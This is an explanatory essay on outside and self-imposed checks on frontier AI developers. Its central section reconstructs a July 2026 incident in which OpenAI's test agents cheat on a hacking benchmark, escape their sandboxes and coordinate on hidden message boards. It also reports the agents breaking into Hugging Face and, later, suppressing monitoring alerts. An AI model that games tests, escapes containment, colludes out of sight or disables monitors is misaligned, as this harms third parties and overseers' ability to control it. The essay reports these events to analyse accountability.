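# Liability, certification and treaties as checks on the organisations that build AI

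## Why the organisations that build AI are a source of risk

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who worry about what these organisations may do have proposed three main outside checks. Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes. Certification requires a developer to show an outside body, through audits, that it meets a standard. Treaties commit governments to hold the developers on their territory to agreed limits. These proposals rest on the assumption that the danger from advanced AI depends partly on who builds it and under what pressures, which must be argued for separately.

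The argument starts with a developer's decisions about what to build, which tests to run, when to release and how much to tell anyone else. Given the same model and the same worrying test result, one developer may hold the model back for two months while another releases it within days, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two developers apart. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that trade secrets and confidentiality agreements surround the most advanced models, so governments and most academic scientists mostly know only what the companies have chosen to disclose. By contrast, a regulator can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart.

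In early 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in a crash that would probably not have happened at a company under less pressure. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that the engineers feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and that they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

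### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. Suppose, for example, that two more months of testing would cost a developer 2 units and prevent harm worth 10, of which the developer would have borne 1 through lost customers and a damaged reputation. Society as a whole would gain 8 from the testing, but the developer would lose 1, so it declines. Nobody in the company has to be callous for this to happen, since the decision follows from ordinary financial reasoning. Testing becomes worthwhile for the developer only if it expects to bear more than 2 of the 10 units of harm.

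Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies this reasoning to preparation for failures, such as agreed emergency plans. A firm that slows down or keeps spare capacity bears the full cost, while everyone shares the benefit, including firms that contributed nothing. Firms therefore invest too little in preparation. Mengesha adds that companies also benefit from keeping their commitments vague, because precise ones would reduce their flexibility in dealing with regulators and competitors.

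### Racing

If a rival takes 3 units of business while the developer is testing, the precaution costs the developer 5 and still saves it only 1. The gain to society remains 8, because the 3 units only move from one firm to another. But the precaution now pays for the developer only if it expects to bear more than half of the harm, whereas a little over a fifth was enough before. This is a race dynamic, in which each developer cuts precautions because it fears that a less careful rival will get ahead.

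*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

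Take the case where no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The loss is *ε*/*n*, since the team wins one time in *n* and then runs the extra risk. The teams stop cutting where gain and loss are equal, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

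or full safety where that figure reaches 1. With *μ* = 1 and enmity at its maximum, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, an even chance of disaster. Five teams settle at 0.2. Halve the enmity and two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk.

Knowledge of capabilities unexpectedly increases the risk. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the formulas give a risk of two thirds whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. One exception is that extra teams lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

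These percentages describe the model and are not forecasts, since real developers run many races and can change their precautions as they go. Two features of the model still matter for what follows. First, the teams cut safety even though they would lose their whole prize in a disaster, and the model does not count harm to the public. Second, the information that raises the risk is about the teams' capability. The model has no inspector to tell each team how careful the others are, as an audit or a treaty inspection would try to do.

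Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a related point. People usually classify AI risks as misuse or accidents, which focuses attention on the last person or machine in a long chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue for a "structural" view as well, because in many situations changing one actor's behaviour leaves the risk about the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what triggered the slide. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the structural conditions through regulation and liability, and the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. Changing these conditions between countries is harder because no legitimate authority stands above the states.

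### Accidents without a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, but they treat organisational failure as a separate risk because accidents also happen where competition is weak. Their cases include the 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people after a procedural failure and poor maintenance. In a smaller case from AI, researchers at OpenAI were cleaning up code when they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward they were using to train a model to write uplifting text. Nobody stopped the training overnight, and the model learned to produce hate-filled and sexually explicit text.

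The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen sooner or later in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a relief valve stuck open, the operators faced contradictory readings, and a maintenance tag covered the lights that showed the position of another valve. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because they also add complexity.

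In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to play safe and fails anyway. He says that Chernobyl and Fukushima were not such cases. Better incentives could have prevented an accident caused by bad management, but they can do little against a true normal accident, and Perrow advised abandoning some plants with catastrophic potential.

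The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to accept a danger they have seen, using the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. They tried repairs, including a heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance, in which each departure from the rule that ends well makes the next one look ordinary. On the eve of the launch, engineers warned about the cold but could not prove their case. In Astronomy, Vaughan insists that the managers thought the launch was safe and did not knowingly push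 for a risky one.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same drift in frontier developers. It argues that pressure to ship puts the burden of proof on whoever urges caution, and that each release that ends without catastrophe lowers the safety standard for the next. Warnings from safety staff may never reach the people who decide, and outside bodies fall further behind each year. This description is plausible, but the paper concedes that "consistency is not proof", because the departure of safety researchers and the rewriting of safety policies would also fit companies that are learning. It proposes looking at what prompts policy changes, since a response to new safety evidence suggests learning and a response to a competitor suggests drift. Nobody has yet run this test across the industry in a way that settles the question.

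The two AI papers disagree about Challenger. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a disaster that happened without competitive pressure, since the space race had largely faded by 1986, while Barkett and colleagues blame a launch schedule that had slipped several times. Both can be right, because an organisation can put itself under pressure without a rival. Ending the AI race, if that were possible, would therefore leave this source of danger in place.

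Some organisations do run hazardous technology for long periods without major accidents. Partly in reply to Perrow, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid, and called the successful ones high-reliability organisations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) reviews the habits they found. Staff study every near miss and treat a period without problems as a sign that they are not looking hard enough, the opposite of what NASA inferred. They hold adversarial reviews and rehearse surprises. A small group watches the whole system at all times, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

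How far this carries over to AI developers is uncertain. The researchers selected organisations that had avoided accidents, so the habits they found may explain the safety record less than they seem to. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists limited trial-and-error learning among the typical traits, but much of AI development proceeds by trial and error. The engineering paper *Beyond Normal Accidents* criticises both schools and calls Perrow's needlessly pessimistic. Still, the research gives some reason to think that how people run a dangerous system affects how often it fails.

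### The technical objection

A developer as careful as the best-run aircraft carrier may still fail, because nobody knows how to make the AI it is building safe. Hadfield writes that there is no scientific understanding of how or why current models work, or of which capabilities may emerge as they grow. A NASA engineer could take out an O-ring and measure the erosion, but Barkett and colleagues concede that people often cannot say whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a warning or normal for that system. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the practices of high-reliability organisations are no panacea.

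This is a sound objection to the view that good management is enough, but management still matters because somebody has to decide what to do about an unsolved problem, and waiting is one of the options. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be reliable. At 15 public events, face-recognition software helped the South Wales Police catch 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. He thinks officers with time to check each match could perhaps tolerate those errors, but the same flaw would be too dangerous in a body camera worn by an officer in a gunfight.

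Incentives also affect the technical work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from disasters in other fields, argues that they shift effort towards new functions and away from risk assessment, which people in organisations often see as a cost and a delay. A developer in a hurry is then less likely to solve the problem that the objection calls unsolved. Where no safe system exists, an outside check can at most hold the developer back. A check at release may come too late, as it would have in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped containment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

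### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is exposed to AI risks and who ought to deal with them. Following the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, they saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their answers. They scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 for each of 24 risks.

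| Actor | Typical median for vulnerability | Typical median for responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Members of the public affected by AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4–5 for responsibility. So, as in the invented example, the people best placed to prevent the harm are not the ones most exposed to it, and Saeri and colleagues draw the same conclusion about incentives. The experts also estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states leads to a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes, and about a 7% chance if governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion.

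Those percentages deserve less weight than the pattern in the table. The respondents were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than experienced forecasters do. Responsibility is also partly a moral question, which a survey cannot settle. The study did not ask which remedies would work, but it warns that the two parties with most responsibility may weaken together, since a developer under competitive pressure has a motive to lobby its regulator for softer rules.

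### Where each mechanism acts

Liability applies after harm occurs, but it is meant to make developers careful beforehand because they expect to pay. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm it caused only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the injured person has to show what reasonable care would have been. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it took reasonable care. If strict liability charged the developer in the example with all 10 units, the precaution would be worth taking even against the rival, because the developer would spend 5 to save 10. This assumes that victims can prove their case and that the developer has the money.

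Audits and certification can take effect before harm occurs. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's systems or procedures and reports its findings. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. If the law requires a certificate for sale and the standard includes the precaution, every developer in that market has to spend the 2 units, and the rival can no longer gain 3.

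Treaties can cover rivals in other countries, beyond the reach of a country's own courts and inspectors. The parties check each other's compliance through treaty verification, which includes declarations, monitoring and inspections. The treaty has to require the precaution, and each government has to enforce that requirement at home. Easing the rivalry would not be enough, because a developer with no rival would still spend 2 on the precaution to save 1.

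The managers Vaughan studied pose a problem for all of these checks. The threat of a lawsuit deters people who foresee the harm and weigh what it would cost them, but these managers believed the launch was safe. Barkett and colleagues conclude that more rules and accountability probably won't be enough alone, because the drift happens while everyone is following procedure. They would add safety staff whom the people under pressure to ship cannot overrule, and outside evaluators who take no money from the developer, don't depend on its cooperation for access and can publish what they find.

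## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and test failures at other developers

Hugging Face runs a platform on which people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a group of outside investigators have all published accounts of the attack, so it is an unusually good chance to check the organisational argument's claim about how much decisions inside a frontier developer matter.

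An agent here is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and should have had no contact with the internet or with the other agents.

### When it began and how large it was

The published accounts start on different dates because they count from different events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) goes back to 12 May, when an agent in training first left a note for others on a shared internal server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one of Redwood Research, investigated from outside OpenAI. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*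 gives 26 June as the formal start of the period OpenAI let them examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July, the day from which nearly all the investigators' material dates.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' use of other parties' systems to reach Hugging Face. The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Counting from that date gives the "two-and-a-half days" in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

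| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on a shared server |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI notices |
| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to the tests and let them run |
| 4–7 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
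| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 later joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

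The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out which answers to submit, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. Agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and some refused to take part.

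### Who noticed, and who told whom

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to search security data for unusual patterns. It disclosed the attack on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had told law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines, and the company advises other defenders to have one ready in advance.

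OpenAI did not yet know it was the attacker when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, but their activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure had triggered it. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, which is how OpenAI learned that it was the attacker (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

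OpenAI told the victim about the attack on the day it found out and told the public the next day. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew. It is also unclear when OpenAI learned of an earlier case. According to IBTimes UK, a complaint California has since filed against OpenAI alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. OpenAI's spokesman said in October that the company had notified affected organisations. If staff knew of the alleged access in June, the decision to resume testing in July is much harder to defend, but if they learned of it only later, their monitoring had missed another intrusion.

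### The decisions inside OpenAI

OpenAI deliberately switched off some safeguards because filters that block hacking requests prevent testers from measuring how well a model can hack, which OpenAI wants to know before it decides how to protect a release. This is a good reason to remove the filters, but not to go without monitoring, since a program can read an agent's reasoning and raise an alarm without changing what the agent can do. OpenAI ran such programs, called chain-of-thought monitors, on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, although it made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

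OpenAI also reran the test with the instructions and supporting software used in its public products, and found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary and again comes from the company's own experiment.

All the agents in the test environment installed software from one shared server, which could reach the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that this arrangement balanced security against usefulness, given what it understood of the threat at the time. It ran a test there whose creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and it gave some agents enough computing budget to keep trying for days. The research model had also received training meant to make it more persistent and better at working with other agents, and some training tasks had rewarded it for getting round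 restrictions.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats as the main news in the technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems, and advised that the run could continue. By 5 July the agents had crashed the server, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They revoked credentials, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about, and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. The leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the message board, although colleagues had already seen it twice. Testing resumed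 on 7 July, and agents had a new message board running on 8 July.

OpenAI's staff repaired the broken server quickly and fairly thoroughly in July. But they treated the episode as a software flaw, when the larger problem was how the agents were using the flaw. The company now concedes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents.

This looks much like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, and it fits the warning from Barkett and colleagues that bad news may not reach the people who decide. The comparison with NASA is imperfect, though, because NASA's engineers lived with O-ring erosion for years, whereas only about six weeks passed between the first sighting at OpenAI and the restart. And the staff on duty on 27 June may simply have misjudged how serious the activity was, without having come to regard it as normal. It was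 not a "normal accident" in Perrow's sense, because OpenAI could have tried harder by using monitors it already had.

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. For *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 of free use of its models. They delegated most of the reading of some 1,300 very long transcripts to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though they state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgement calls in the drafting. The report therefore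 gives strong evidence about the agents and very little about the company. A commenter on its LessWrong copy asked for the kind of access that the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, has.

### One company's culture, or everyone's problem

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the test environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In a statement, Bonta blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered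 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Good evidence supports part of what Pusateri says. METR has collected 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will fix this.

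So other developers' agents also tend to cheat and stray out of bounds. But Bonta's charge is about what OpenAI did with agents it knew to be dangerous, and we can't tell from incidents elsewhere whether another developer would have let the test run on 27 June.

A developer that looks harder finds more incidents, so counting them won't settle the matter. OpenAI itself reported the more than 80 losses of control that California cites, and a company with worse monitoring might have reported ten. A fair comparison would need the rate of serious incidents per thousand test runs, with the same monitoring applied to every developer's logs. If OpenAI's rate were then much higher than the others, that would strongly support Bonta's reading.

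An experiment could help to separate the effects of the models themselves from the effects of how a company runs them. Outside testers could put several developers' models into a copy of OpenAI's July environment, and put OpenAI's research model under the other developers' controls. If every model misbehaved in OpenAI's environment and hardly any did under a rival's controls, the fault would lie mainly with OpenAI's choices. If the models broke out even under the best controls anyone has, the cause would be technical. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is a small part of this experiment, and it is some evidence that something could have been done. METR is asking for roughly this kind of access. It wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data.

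A claim about culture also needs evidence of motive. After the Uber crash of 2018, the engineers' reason for switching off the emergency brake became public. Comparable evidence here would show why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June, who wanted to restart on 7 July, and whether anyone had a release date or a competitor in mind. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the processes behind its response, and the lawsuit may reveal internal messages.

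Those messages could also show that Pusateri's answer covers two different situations. Every laboratory may have the problem because nobody knows how to solve it, or because none of them will slow down while its rivals carry on. In the second case, the cause would be industry-wide but not technical. The published facts support a middle view, in which models across the industry share a bad tendency and OpenAI's choices allowed its models to act on it. They do not yet show why OpenAI made those choices.

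### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July, but it found another version from the same family still running on 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. When it published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI says these measures significantly set back its research, and it moved staff from that research to security and safety work.

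It has since built stricter sandboxes and cut off more of its research systems from the internet. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. For models in the class of Astra, its next model at the time, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools.

Organisationally, the most interesting change is that staff on call are now expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the default was to continue, and the run went on because nobody saw a need to stop it.

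According to OpenAI's timeline, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords, keys and similar secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If the new rule had applied and staff had classed the alert as severe, the tests would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

OpenAI wrote these rules for itself, and its own committees oversee them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) adds that the technical report leaves open which standards and governance structures the whole industry should adopt.

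According to California's complaint, as described by the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for discovering and reporting this. But the 30-minute rule starts with an alert, so it doesn't help if an agent can suppress that alert. OpenAI's long-term aim is to shut down severe cases automatically, which would remove the delay while people decide but would depend on the same monitors.

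## Limits that developers set for themselves

OpenAI can rewrite the monitoring rules it adopted after the July attack. Other promises by frontier developers have the same weakness, and some developers have tried to make theirs harder to break. The most ambitious attempts gave control of the company to people whose first duty was not to its investors.

### Boards that answer to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, when it needed more money than donors would give, it set up a for-profit subsidiary and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors had a duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and investors accepted a cap on their returns. On paper, the board could stop a product or dismiss the chief executive even if investors lost everything.

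The board used this power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days the company had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

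OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out, because most of the company's value lay in employees who could leave. His removal was a poor test of how a board would handle a dangerous model. The directors gave the staff almost no reasons, and according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about safety or the pace of development. A board that could point to a specific danger might keep the support of more staff.

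In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The change removed the caps on returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, allowed the change on certain conditions. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a release. These conditions are stronger than an ordinary company promise because state officials can enforce them. But when the new structure began, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company board they were supposed to oversee.

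Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. In 2023 it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this provision by saying the arrangement was experimental, and said that the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power.

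OpenAI's old board could dismiss the chief executive directly, while Anthropic's trustees have to work through the directors they elect. Shareholders could also use the override to weaken the Trust when its decisions cost them most. But Anthropic's investors knew about the Trust when they bought in, which may make a revolt less likely. No public conflict has yet tested this. Pressure from shareholders will probably grow, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). The Trust also offers no protection against a walkout like the one at OpenAI.

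### The pledge to pause

A company can also write down in advance what would make it stop developing or releasing a model. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required certain safeguards. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it against misuse and theft. Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release whenever it lacked the safeguards that a model's capabilities required.

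Such a pledge is useful because the company makes it before it knows which product it will have to hold back. But Anthropic set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and could amend the policy. By October 2024 it had added a note that it might lower its requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) treats that clause as a sign of how little a company can promise while its rivals are not bound by similar limits.

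Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge. Anthropic would now consider holding back a dangerous model only if the company had a significant lead over its competitors. It separated the safeguards it would adopt alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and careful developers will lose the chance to do safety research on the newest models. It also said that its tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to provide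 the strongest safeguards without government help.

Critics replied that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a developer that pauses then could fall behind, and that the new condition removes the pledge in that case. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition and none had a significant lead, none would pause, even if they all thought their models were dangerous. Chris Painter of METR worried that without sharp thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever triggering a warning.

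A developer that pauses prevents accidents with its own model, whatever its rivals do. If OpenAI had halted its tests on 27 June, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face in July. This is a reason to pause even though, as Anthropic rightly says, a pause by one of several close rivals gives the world little extra time.

Barkett and colleagues proposed a test for telling drift from learning, and its results here are mixed. Anthropic cited its rivals, which suggests drift, but it also cited what it had learned about the limits of its tests.

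Developers still hold back at times. OpenAI's pause in August was expensive, and 80,000 Hours calls it admirable, but the company itself decided when to end it. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested.

### The White House Accord

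A promise that rivals also make might work better than one a company makes alone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company agreed to four layers of checks. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

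| What each company agreed to | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
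| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Even these dates could slip, since the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the date set for them. The meeting produced a timetable, but there was still no evidence of whether the Accord works, such as a change that a company made because of an auditor's finding.

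No court can enforce the Accord, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation and sets no penalty for breaking it. The signers agreed only that turning the four layers into law might be sensible later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise may sometimes qualify. But it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise as general as having "robust" controls.

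Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines. The auditor judges whether the controls work as the company intends, not whether they are good enough. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the July tests, so an auditor who checked only the existing monitors could have passed every one of those monitors. The signers also did not agree on any result that would oblige them to delay a model.

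### Slowing down together

Some people inside the industry also want an agreement about speed. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

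Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed him what a group of misaligned agents can do. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

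Amodei would let companies keep training models, but he wants them to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so. He proposes that each company give evaluators from an organisation such as METR the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI followed.

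A company can admit evaluators on its own, but limits on the rate of progress require an agreement between competitors, and American competition law restricts such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts treat price-fixing and bare agreements to restrict output as illegal "per se", without examining their effects, and judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm to it.

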